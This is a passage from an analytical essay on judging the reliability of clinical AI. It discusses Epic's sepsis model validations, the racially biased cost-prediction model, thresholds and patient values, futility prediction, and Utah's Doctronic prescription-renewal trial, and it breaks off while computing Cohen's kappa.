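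Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured an AUC of 0.63. Their counts, with an alert at a score of 6 or more, give this table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
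| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18% of all hospital patients. About 12% of the alerts were correct, so doctors would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. Many of the correct alerts gave doctors no new information. Only 183 patients, or one in 38 of those with an alert, had sepsis that doctors had not treated with timely antibiotics.

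Epic calculated its own figure correctly but used a different label, as Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan work, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The company counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician stepped in, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised it.

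A second Michigan study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), covered 77,000 hospital patients. Over the whole stay, the model's AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when the researchers used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the usual test for an infection in the blood, it was 0.53, hardly better than chance. The record that the model scored included orders for tests and treatment, so the model was partly detecting that a doctor was already worried.

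An explanation might have exposed this early. The first Epic model was a logistic regression, like the one the pneumonia researchers chose in the 1990s, and antibiotics were among its features. A doctor who saw that an order for antibiotics raised the risk score would have understood the problem at once. The model was opaque mainly because Epic kept its details secret. But the Michigan researchers found the fault without the weights, by checking what the model's score had been when a doctor could still have used it.

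### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It is a large set of decision trees with 66 features and is harder to follow than the first. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, and let hospitals retune the model on data from their own past patients. In an excerpt from Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company points out that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model.

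Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions across 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, and the old version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the doctors had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis. The less readable model performed better because its makers had corrected the label and the inputs.

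Most of its alerts are still false. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a blood count has not come back. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, so the AUC does not cover them. They made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan.

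How researchers count can also change the result a great deal. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. They first used one score per patient, taking the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for the others. The AUC was 0.86, with 6 false alerts for every true one. They then took the scores hour by hour, as a doctor on the ward would receive them, and checked whether sepsis followed each one within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

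The first method overstates the model's accuracy, partly because it ignores any false alarm that a patient with sepsis set off days before becoming ill. The other patients also had a median stay of under five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues then simulated a hospital that silences repeat alerts for eight hours, and the AUC fell to 0.53 because an early false alarm could silence a later true one. However, they used the version that Epic had not tuned to their hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues used tuned versions, also judged every score separately, and got AUCs between 0.75 and 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. Local tuning may explain much of the difference.

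According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### When the patients or the pictures change

The first Epic sepsis model's results in nine hospitals illustrate distribution shift. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, perhaps because sepsis is harder to pick out in people who are already very sick. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 across the same nine hospitals, and a pooled estimate of 0.65 across 11 sites.

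Patel and colleagues also looked at Epic's other tools. Independent tests of its index for patients who are getting worse gave an AUC of 0.79, almost exactly what Epic had reported. Epic's figures for its sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care tools were too high, so a buyer cannot tell from marketing which tools will perform as reported.

Even a tuned model needs different settings in different places. Four health systems tested the new Epic model, and to catch 60% of sepsis cases they needed alert thresholds of 14, 29, 35 and 37. A score of 20 would set off an alert at the Michigan system, where the threshold was 14, but not at the other three.

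New mammograms can also differ from the ones a program was tested on. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography program on 115,973 old mammograms from the British National Health Service. The program caught 54% of the cancers, compared with 44% for the first human reader. When researchers ran it on new mammograms at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the cases differed enough from the old ones that they had to reset its threshold. With the old threshold, it would have recalled too many women or too few. A silent run like this is cheap and finds the error before it harms a patient.

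For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that were using a Google program to look for diabetic eye disease. Thailand had around 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, so a program that could do the first check was appealing. But nurses often had to photograph eyes in poor light, and the program rejected many of those images.

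Rejecting an image is safer than guessing, but it leaves the patient without an answer, and the usual measures don't count it. Suppose that 100 patients at a clinic have the disease, and that the program rejects 20 of their images and catches 90% of the cases in the other 80, which is 72 people. If the clinic sends the 20 rejected patients to a specialist and they all go, they lose little more than a day's travel. If none of them can afford the journey, the program has found 72% of the cases, although its makers can truthfully report 90%. The 2018 trial of IDx-DR addressed this by reporting how many patients it got usable images from, but its operators had all followed a standard training course.

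*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a later and larger test in Thailand, with 7,651 patients. The program was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. A retina specialist checked every image as a precaution, so this study too tested software under expert supervision.

An alert can also change the data that people later use to judge it. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if a doctor has ordered a culture and antibiotics. If a high score prompts a doctor to order both for a patient she would otherwise have left alone, that patient may now meet the definition, and the alert will count as correct partly because she followed it. Wong, Currey and colleagues recognise this risk. They found that the number of sepsis diagnoses did not change when the new version of the alert was introduced, which is reassuring, although all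 four health systems had already been using the older one.

The opposite error occurs when a doctor responds to an alert quickly enough to prevent sepsis, because the record will then show a false alarm. A hospital that monitors its software by counting right and wrong alerts may therefore conclude that a useful program is failing. Monitoring breast screening gives more trustworthy results but is slower, since a hospital has to wait two years to find out which cancers it missed.

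### From a good score to a healthier patient

The Michigan figures give a rough idea of how many patients a model's correct alerts could help. Out of every 1,000 hospital stays, about 66 involved sepsis. The first Epic model flagged 22 of these, and in about 5 of the 22 the doctors had not given antibiotics in good time. Those 5 patients had the most to gain, but someone would have had to notice their alerts among about 180, believe them, and act while treatment could still help.

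A trial found a benefit, which is surprising because the model looks almost useless on this arithmetic. Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, reports a randomised study in an emergency department at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, in which Epic's alert led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes without more harmful treatment. The alert went to pharmacists as well as doctors. An emergency department may be the best place for such an alert, because sepsis that starts outside hospital seems easier to predict, and a pharmacist who receives an alert can follow up to get the antibiotics given quickly. One study at one site cannot show that the alert helped patients in the hundreds of other hospitals that had it. But it is the kind of test London asks for, and the software passed it despite its discouraging AUC.

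Studies that do not assign patients at random are harder to interpret. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes research on another sepsis alert, called TREWS, at five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower where a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours. That would be a large benefit if the alert had caused it, but clinicians may confirm an alert sooner when the signs of sepsis are obvious or the ward is quiet, and patients may also do better under those conditions.

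A mediocre model that staff respond to well may therefore help more than an excellent one they have learned to ignore. To justify acting on an output, we need evidence about the model, the people who receive the output, and what they can do about it.

### What a claim of reliability needs

The comparison with drugs works only if "it is reliable" means something like what "it works" means for a drug that has passed its trials. Judging by these cases, the evidence would have to include the following:

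- a label that records what doctors want to know, and a test that uses only information available when they have to decide;
- results for everyone the software will meet, including patients whose image or record it cannot process;
- tests by independent researchers at hospitals unlike the ones that supplied the training data, with the alert threshold checked at each hospital that adopts it;
- a prospective comparison with ordinary care, in which the software has the role it will have in practice, with the outcome and the acceptable margin fixed in advance;
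- monitoring after the launch, which starts again whenever the maker changes the software, and a person with the authority to switch it off.

This kind of testing doesn't require anyone to explain an output. It goes beyond most of Durán's reliability indicators, because a system could do well on those without anyone comparing patients whose care used it with patients whose care did not.

The MASAI trial meets most of the fourth condition and part of the second, but it provides little evidence about hospitals outside Sweden. When hospitals adopted the first Epic model, no published test had shown that it met any of the conditions. The MetroHealth trial came later and was limited to one setting.

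Small hospitals will struggle with the third condition. Suppose a hospital sees 60 patients with sepsis in a year and the alert catches 36 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 60%, but the confidence interval runs from about 47% to 72%, so the staff could not tell a good alert from a mediocre one. They would have to pool their results with other hospitals, and by the time they had enough cases, the patients or the software might have changed. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that every health system test the model locally before relying on it. For many of them, a local test would detect little besides gross failure.

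A randomised trial for each new product and each new version would also be too slow and expensive. A sensible compromise is to ask for more evidence where mistakes are harder to notice. An ECG alarm leads to a scan that soon shows whether the alarm was right, so a good accuracy study and some monitoring may be enough. When a program decides which women's mammograms get only one reader, its mistakes stay hidden for up to two years, so that use called for a trial on the scale of MASAI.

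### What regulators ask for

Regulators require some of this evidence, and how much depends on the product. For autonomous eye screening, the FDA accepted a prospective trial that tested the system against expert grading, with targets fixed beforehand, and did not wait for proof that fewer patients went blind. It also advised the makers of the successor on their endpoints. The standard seems to be lower still for most AI devices, since Lunde found a registered prospective trial for very few of them.

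The 21st Century Cures Act, an American law of 2016, exempts some software that advises doctors from the agency's rules if doctors can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. Lawmakers treated an explanation as a reason to ask for less evidence. That is dangerous because an explanation doesn't by itself make a model accurate. Even if Epic had published every weight in its first model, so that doctors could follow each score, two-thirds of the sepsis cases would still have gone without an alert.

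In 2021, Singh called for more regulatory oversight of clinical software, and for more open models that outsiders can test and hospitals can switch off. Hospitals have had to do much of this checking themselves, and Wong, Currey and colleagues note that many install sepsis alerts without checking them.

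## The cost model that underrated Black patients' illness, and what accuracy measures

Epic's first sepsis model did badly partly because it learned from a poor label, and the second did better once the company chose another. Epic and its critics agreed that the software should find sepsis, but sometimes people disagree about what software should predict. A good accuracy figure can't settle that disagreement, because accuracy measures only how well predictions match the chosen label.

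The best-known example is a model that American health systems used to select patients for care management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses a team of nurses to coordinate their treatment, as well as more appointments with their family doctor. Places are expensive, so health systems rely on software to find the patients who should get them. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

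Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used model at a large academic hospital. They had its inputs, scores and label, along with the patients' later medical records, access that outsiders seldom get for a commercial product. The data covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black insured primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with the top 3% of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider a place for any others above the 55th percentile.

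### Accurate about cost

The model used a year of insurance claims, including the patient's age, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, to predict total medical costs for the following year. Race was not among the inputs. Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs the following year, so an auditor who checked only costs would have found almost nothing wrong. Among patients with a median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

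Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings confirmed the difference. Black patients' HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher, a gap that earlier research links to a 30% difference in mortality.

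The model underrated Black patients' illness because their care cost less than that of equally sick White patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients, but their care cost only 12% more. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes. Poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work even if they have insurance. Some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat them differently. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers assigned them a Black doctor.

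Whatever the mix of causes, people who receive less treatment for an illness have lower medical bills, and the model learned to predict those lower bills. Leaving race out of the inputs didn't prevent this, because the claims still recorded how much care each patient had received.

### A different label, different patients

Obermeyer and colleagues first simulated a programme that treated equally ill people equally. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the people on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used no new model, so it does not show what a better label would achieve.

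To test that, they trained three models of their own on two-thirds of the data and tried them on the rest. The models differed only in their label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest. The middle columns give these patients' share of everyone's costs and illnesses.

| Label | All costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
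| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, and none did very badly on the others, so any of the three could be defended as accurate. Yet Black patients made up nearly twice as large a share of those selected by the model that predicted chronic conditions as of those selected by the model that predicted total cost.

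Testing the commercial model on more patients would not have exposed the fault as long as the tests scored it against cost. Even a model that predicted every bill exactly would have ranked a sick patient who got little care below a healthier one who got a lot. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the model's scores with the patients' health.

Explaining individual scores would probably not have helped much either. A doctor who learned that a patient scored high because of last year's hospital stays and drug bills would have found that reasonable. She needed to know that the score predicted cost, and the maker of a black box can disclose that in one sentence.

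The kind of trial London wants would have caught the fault only if the researchers had measured the right outcome. A trial that looked at money saved might have favoured the cost model, while one that measured patients' health and reported it separately by race could have counted against it.

Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, but they corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores, while keeping the number enrolled from each band the same, would have given about 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. Human review is a weak safeguard when the score is the main reason a patient comes to the doctor's attention.

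### What has happened to the model since

Obermeyer and colleagues told the model's maker about their findings, and the maker repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined health with cost, keeping the data, inputs and training method the same. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

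This is a good result for so small a change, though it comes from a test on records. When the study came out, the two sides were still working on a version for a future release. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) identifies the model as Optum's ImpactPro, includes it among systems still in use, and lists healthcare costs as what it predicts. Neither paper establishes whether hospitals have received a version with the corrected label.

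The company's approach was not unusual. A Society of Actuaries evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, had measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) discusses the case alongside Watson for Oncology and the Epic Sepsis Model, and proposes giving someone a defined duty to monitor and correct such software at each stage of its life.

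### What the programme is for

The makers of the cost model made a value judgement when they chose its label. Value judgements are also involved in deciding how high a risk has to be before doctors act on it, and in predicting something that is itself a judgement, such as whether a treatment is futile. These three cases need different remedies.

Predicting cost had some logic, since one aim of care management is to save money, and the patients who will cost most may have the most to gain. Obermeyer and colleagues answer that such programmes don't reduce costs overall. They work mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, but they increase spending on primary care and help at home. So even an insurer that cared only about money might do better to predict avoidable costs.

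That part of the dispute is factual, because data can show whether cost tracks illness and whether programmes save money. But someone has to decide whether a hospital should give its places to the sickest patients, to those who would benefit most, or to those whose care it could make cheaper. Data can't settle that, and the choice of label puts a decision into practice even if nobody discussed it.

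Better labels also have defects. A count of chronic conditions gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure. It also includes only conditions that doctors have diagnosed, and Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits than White patients despite being sicker. The count may therefore still understate their illness. Rearrest has a similar defect as a label for crime.

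Social scientists have long worried about validity, meaning whether a measurement captures what they want to know. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) applies this idea to predictive software. It proposes that developers discuss, and answer in writing, questions about whether the task is legitimate and the data suitable. If the makers of the cost model had written down that they wanted to find sick people and would measure sickness by spending, a colleague might have objected before the model was used on any patients.

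### A missed infection against needless antibiotics

Even when software predicts exactly the right thing, the prediction doesn't settle what to do. In Durán and Jongsma's case of the premature baby at risk of sepsis, simple arithmetic shows how it can be reasonable either to give antibiotics at once or to wait for symptoms.

Suppose that treating a baby early prevents the harm of a missed infection, and that treating a baby who would have stayed well does some harm through side effects. A doctor who wants to do the least harm on average should treat when

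risk × harm of a missed infection > (1 − risk) × harm of needless antibiotics.

If a missed infection is r times as bad as needless antibiotics, this means treating whenever the risk is above

1 / (1 + r).

If a missed infection is four times as bad, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. If the two are equally bad, it is 1/2, or 50%.

Now suppose a well-calibrated program predicts a risk of 30% for each of 100 babies. Treating them all means 70 needless courses of antibiotics. Waiting means 30 missed infections. Counting one needless course as one unit of harm gives these totals:

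| | Treat all 100 | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| A missed infection is four times as bad | 70 | 120 |
| The two are equally bad | 70 | 30 |

The first group of doctors should treat and the second should wait, even though both have the same accurate output, because they weigh the two harms differently. At a 30% risk of infection, treating is the better choice when a missed infection is more than about 2.3 times as bad as needless antibiotics.

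The sum leaves out that a doctor who waits can still treat at the first symptom, so she risks the harm of a delay, which may be smaller than the harm of an untreated infection. It also leaves out that needless antibiotics encourage resistant bacteria, which harm other patients. Such facts could bring the two groups closer together, but they would still have to decide how much each harm matters.

Accuracy still matters here. If the program's scores were half what they should be, it would give these babies a 15% risk, and both groups would wait. The first group would be acting against its own values without knowing it. A sharper program would also reduce disputes. If it gave nearly every baby a risk below 5% or above 80%, the two groups would disagree only about the few babies in between.

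Which of two programs is better also depends on how the harms are weighed. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. One invented program misses 5 of the ill patients and raises 180 false alarms, while another misses 15 and raises 45. The second has higher overall accuracy, 94% against 81.5%, but that measure counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as 20, the first program does less harm, 280 units against 345. The two programs do equal harm when a miss is 13.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

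A hospital that asks for the "most accurate" program has already taken a position, perhaps without noticing, on how to trade sensitivity against specificity. Reporting the two separately makes the tradeoff visible, but someone still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

### Whose threshold

Many diagnostic programs make this decision for every patient by raising an alarm above a fixed score. In *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022) object to such built-in thresholds because patients differ in how they feel about false positives and false negatives. They want clinicians to find out what each patient values. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, gives the example of a scan that may need following up. One patient may dread an unnecessary procedure, while another would accept several to avoid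 missing a serious illness.

If the program only sorts scans into "normal" and "abnormal", neither patient can act on this preference. A patient whose risk is just under the threshold gets the same "normal" result as one whose risk is close to zero. The obvious remedy is to show the doctor the estimated risk and let her set the threshold with the patient.

This has little to do with opacity. A paper scoring sheet with a fixed cut-off would impose the same trade-off, although a reader could see the cut-off. Durán and Jongsma similarly blame the lack of choice, rather than opacity, when software recommends only one treatment.

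The proposal by Birch and colleagues is persuasive for decisions that a doctor and patient make together, but it is harder to follow in mass screening. The Swedish breast screening programme could hardly have interviewed 50,000 women to decide which of their mammograms needed a second radiologist, and a health system also has to consider how many radiologists it has. A common threshold seems fair in screening if the people who set it publish it with their reasons. Patients also need help comparing errors. Few could say whether missing a cancer is 10 or 50 times as bad as a needless biopsy, and a doctor who describes the options badly may lead them to the answer she expected.

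### Futile treatment and good outcomes

Everyone could at least agree afterwards whether the baby had developed the infection, but there is no such agreement about some medical terms. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors dispute whether certain illnesses exist, and they describe diagnosis and treatment decisions as evaluative judgements. "Futile" is an extreme example. When an intensive care doctor declares treatment futile, she usually withdraws it and the patient dies.

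Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, distinguish two broad meanings of futility. On the quantitative view, a treatment is futile if it has too small a chance of doing any good overall. But any threshold, whether 1% or 0.01%, is arbitrary, and a patient who is otherwise certain to die may reasonably want to try a treatment that is very unlikely to work. On the qualitative view, a treatment is futile if the life it would preserve is too poor. For instance, surgery may clear a permanently unconscious patient's blocked bowel without giving her any awareness. But people disagree about what makes a life too poor and who may make that judgment. Doctors sometimes also call a treatment futile when they mean that it costs too much.

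Suppose a program's makers claim that it identifies futile treatment with 95% accuracy. If they checked its outputs against the decisions of hospital ethics committees, the 95% measures agreement with those committees. If they checked them against deaths, it measures how well the program predicted death, and a reader has to supply the judgement that a treatment is futile when the patient dies anyway. A program trained on decisions in one place would also have learned that place's legal rules. Texas lets a doctor withdraw treatment she considers futile after consulting an ethics committee, while Canada does not allow doctors to withdraw potentially life-sustaining treatment on their own authority.

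Even death, which seems the most objective label, is unreliable here, because doctors who believe a prediction of death may stop treatment, and the patient then dies. Prince and colleagues warn that AI could make such self-fulfilling prophecies worse by taking in the results as data. Suppose a program predicts that 100 patients will die, and 20 of them would have survived with treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from all 100, all 100 die. The program then appears to have been right every time, and the records can't show that it would have been right only 80% of the time if treatment had continued.

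The term "good outcome" causes similar problems in more ordinary care. Wang and colleagues discuss a proposal by Jon Kleinberg and others to predict which older Americans would die between one and twelve months after a hip or knee replacement, and to give their places to other patients. Two of Kleinberg's co-authors, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, later worked on the study of the cost model. Under the proposal, replacing the riskiest 10% would avoid 10,512 "futile" operations and redirect $158 million a year, but it would also delay surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived.

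Roughly four in five of the people the program turned away would therefore have lived through the year. Even for the others, it is debatable whether surgery would have been "futile". A woman who dies ten months after a hip replacement may have spent eight of them walking without pain. Another might gladly have given up her place to avoid the recovery. Wang and colleagues say that patients may value the operation differently and accept different risks. A more accurate forecast of death would reduce needless delays, but it would not show whether surgery was worthwhile for either woman.

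### The case against deciding by prediction

Wang and colleagues generalise from cases like these to "predictive optimization", their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages and picked eight consequential systems for close study, including the cost model and tools for hiring, lending and child protection.

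Wang and colleagues object to organisations treating an accurate prediction as if it settled what to do, not to prediction itself. A rain forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because the decision doesn't change the weather and the remedy is obvious. Kleinberg and his co-authors had argued that many policy problems are like this, but Wang and colleagues reply that they found none in their study. For example, a student may seem likely to leave a college because he is moving to another city. Extra tutoring won't keep him enrolled, but it might have kept a student with a lower risk.

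Care programmes face the same difficulty. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the real question is who would benefit most, and that health systems simplify it by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs would. If that assumption is wrong, even a perfect measure of illness will select the wrong patients. A very sick patient may already have excellent care, while a moderately ill one may be about to run out of insulin.

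Wang and colleagues add six further objections:

- the label may not match what people care about;
- the people the software judges may differ from those in its training data;
- human lives are hard to predict;
- errors may fall more heavily on some groups than others;
- people cannot effectively contest decisions they do not understand;
- people change their behaviour to get a better score.

They found at least some evidence of every problem in every system. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise, so the public would not have to prove harm each time.

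Putting the burden on developers seems right when a decision is serious and people cannot go elsewhere, but the evidence varies in strength. For a life insurance model, all seven findings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, partly because companies disclose so little. The argument also covers only predictions, so it doesn't apply directly to a program that detects an existing condition, such as a weak heart or a damaged retina, which a further test can check. It also has to be weighed against the alternatives, because human judges and doctors predict badly too and may also confuse a patient's bills with her needs. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm.

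Their favourite alternative is a simple public rule. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities used categories such as age groups, health workers and people with weak immune systems, instead of ranking everyone by predicted risk of death. Health workers came early partly because people thought they deserved it, which a ranking by risk of death would have ignored. Anyone could remember the categories and argue about them. But categories are crude, and well-organised groups can lobby to be included.

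### Fixing the values first

A defender of black boxes can accept most of this and propose that people first decide openly what they want the software to do and how bad each kind of error is, then measure how well it performs. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* makes a version of this reply. Doctors already judge some treatments futile, so Prince and colleagues ask how AI could serve whichever concept of futility a hospital has adopted, without settling which concept is correct. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* goes further and treats evaluation as an opportunity to make values explicit, because nobody can judge an AI system's performance without relying on some values, and stating them is better than leaving them unspoken or in the hands of doctors alone.

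The reply works well for some of the software discussed earlier. The researchers who tested IDx-DR for diabetic eye disease and Transpara for breast screening fixed their targets in advance. These targets were value judgements that critics could see and dispute. The trials could produce clear results because few people doubt that preventing blindness or finding dangerous cancers is worthwhile, and because specialists could check for the disease.

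A health system could announce that the care programme's places are for the sickest patients, choose a measure of sickness, and check the results by race. This works only partly, because the combined label that the researchers tried with the model's maker still required a decision about how much health and cost should each count. Health systems that disagreed about this would need different models, or at least different rankings. The 84% reduction in bias was also calculated using only one measure of illness.

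For the premature baby, this order of work is possible if the program reports a risk and leaves the threshold to people. Without deciding how bad an infection is, a hospital can test whether about 30% of babies given a 30% risk turn out to have one. It can then publish a default, such as treating above 20%, and let doctors and parents depart from it. If people change their minds about the values, they can change the threshold without replacing the program. This doesn't work if the program has learned from doctors' past decisions to treat. Its output then mixes their view of the risk with their view of the two harms, and if the program is a black box, nobody can separate them.

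For futility, choosing the values first may only shift the dispute to that choice. A hospital can adopt a definition of futility and measure a program against it, but a family that rejects the definition has no reason to be persuaded by the program's accuracy. The program could still help by predicting things both sides agree on, such as the chance that the patient will wake. Those predictions would have to be accurate for patients whose treatment continues, because the other patients' records show only that they died.

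Openness also lets people reject a proposed system. Planners once proposed allocating donor kidneys in the United States by a score called Life Years from Transplant, which estimated how much longer a patient would live with a new kidney. Anyone could examine its goal, and the proposal failed. According to Wang and colleagues, one reason was its low accuracy, with an AUC of only 0.68. Another was that the score would have rewarded patients whose kidneys failed young, giving people with kidney disease less reason to look after their kidneys. A higher AUC would not have removed that objection.

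## Utah's trial of AI that renews prescriptions

When an ECG program or a sepsis alert flags a patient, a doctor decides what to do. Utah is testing a program that can renew prescriptions, and under the plan doctors will eventually review only a small share of its decisions. The program's maker, Doctronic, is a start-up best known for a free chatbot that answers health questions.

A patient whose prescription has run out proves her identity online and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle. The program compares the prescription with the records of Surescripts, a network that holds Americans' dispensing histories. It asks her about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness, and applies clinical guidelines. Then it renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a drug or change a dose.

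Doctronic promised to log every step so that reviewers could trace the reasoning. But the program uses generative AI, and the reasoning a language model writes out may not be what produced its answer.

### What the state agreed to

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms of the trial. Despite the word "draft", the parties signed it in October 2025 and announced it on 6 January 2026. The office can relax state rules for a company for a year at a time to study a new use of AI.

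The agreement lists 192 drugs, mostly common treatments for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It also covers birth control pills and some riskier drugs, including the blood thinner apixaban. The list leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory tests, and lithium, which needs them, is not on the list. But this exclusion is not clear-cut, because the memorandum also proposes a blood test for patients who renew chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that is on the list.

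Doctors' oversight decreases over three phases. In phase one, a Utah doctor reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. In phase two, doctors review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone out. In phase three, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The state's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for conduct that would otherwise be unlawful, such as practising without a licence, provided the company keeps to the agreement. It also waived a telehealth rule that would have required the program to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Utah cannot waive federal law, which does not allow AI to prescribe either, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

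Patients kept their right to sue. The agreement makes Doctronic responsible for running and monitoring the program and requires it to cover any losses the state suffers. However, the company claimed in its terms of service that it could not be liable for malpractice, and it capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Under its *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies now may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves.

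Every renewal also names a licensed doctor, but that doctor is only partly accountable for it, although the office presents the name as proof of accountability. The name lets the patient identify the prescriber. Under the agreement, however, the licensing division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber if the doctor has had no direct contact with the patient.

### What 91% agreement measures

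Before the trial, the main evidence was a study, co-written by Doctronic's two founders, of 500 urgent-care consultations. The program's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, so the study hardly tested whether the program can identify when a patient should stop taking a drug after years of use.

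The first results from the trial itself came out in May and covered five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as lab results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The program referred the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who judged 69% of these referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious.

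Per 1,000 requests, those percentages come to:

| | Doctor would renew | Doctor would not renew yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Program passed the case on | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The program and the doctors agreed in 848 cases, or about 85%. A program that renewed everything would have agreed with them in 742, so much of the agreement comes cheaply. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

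kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

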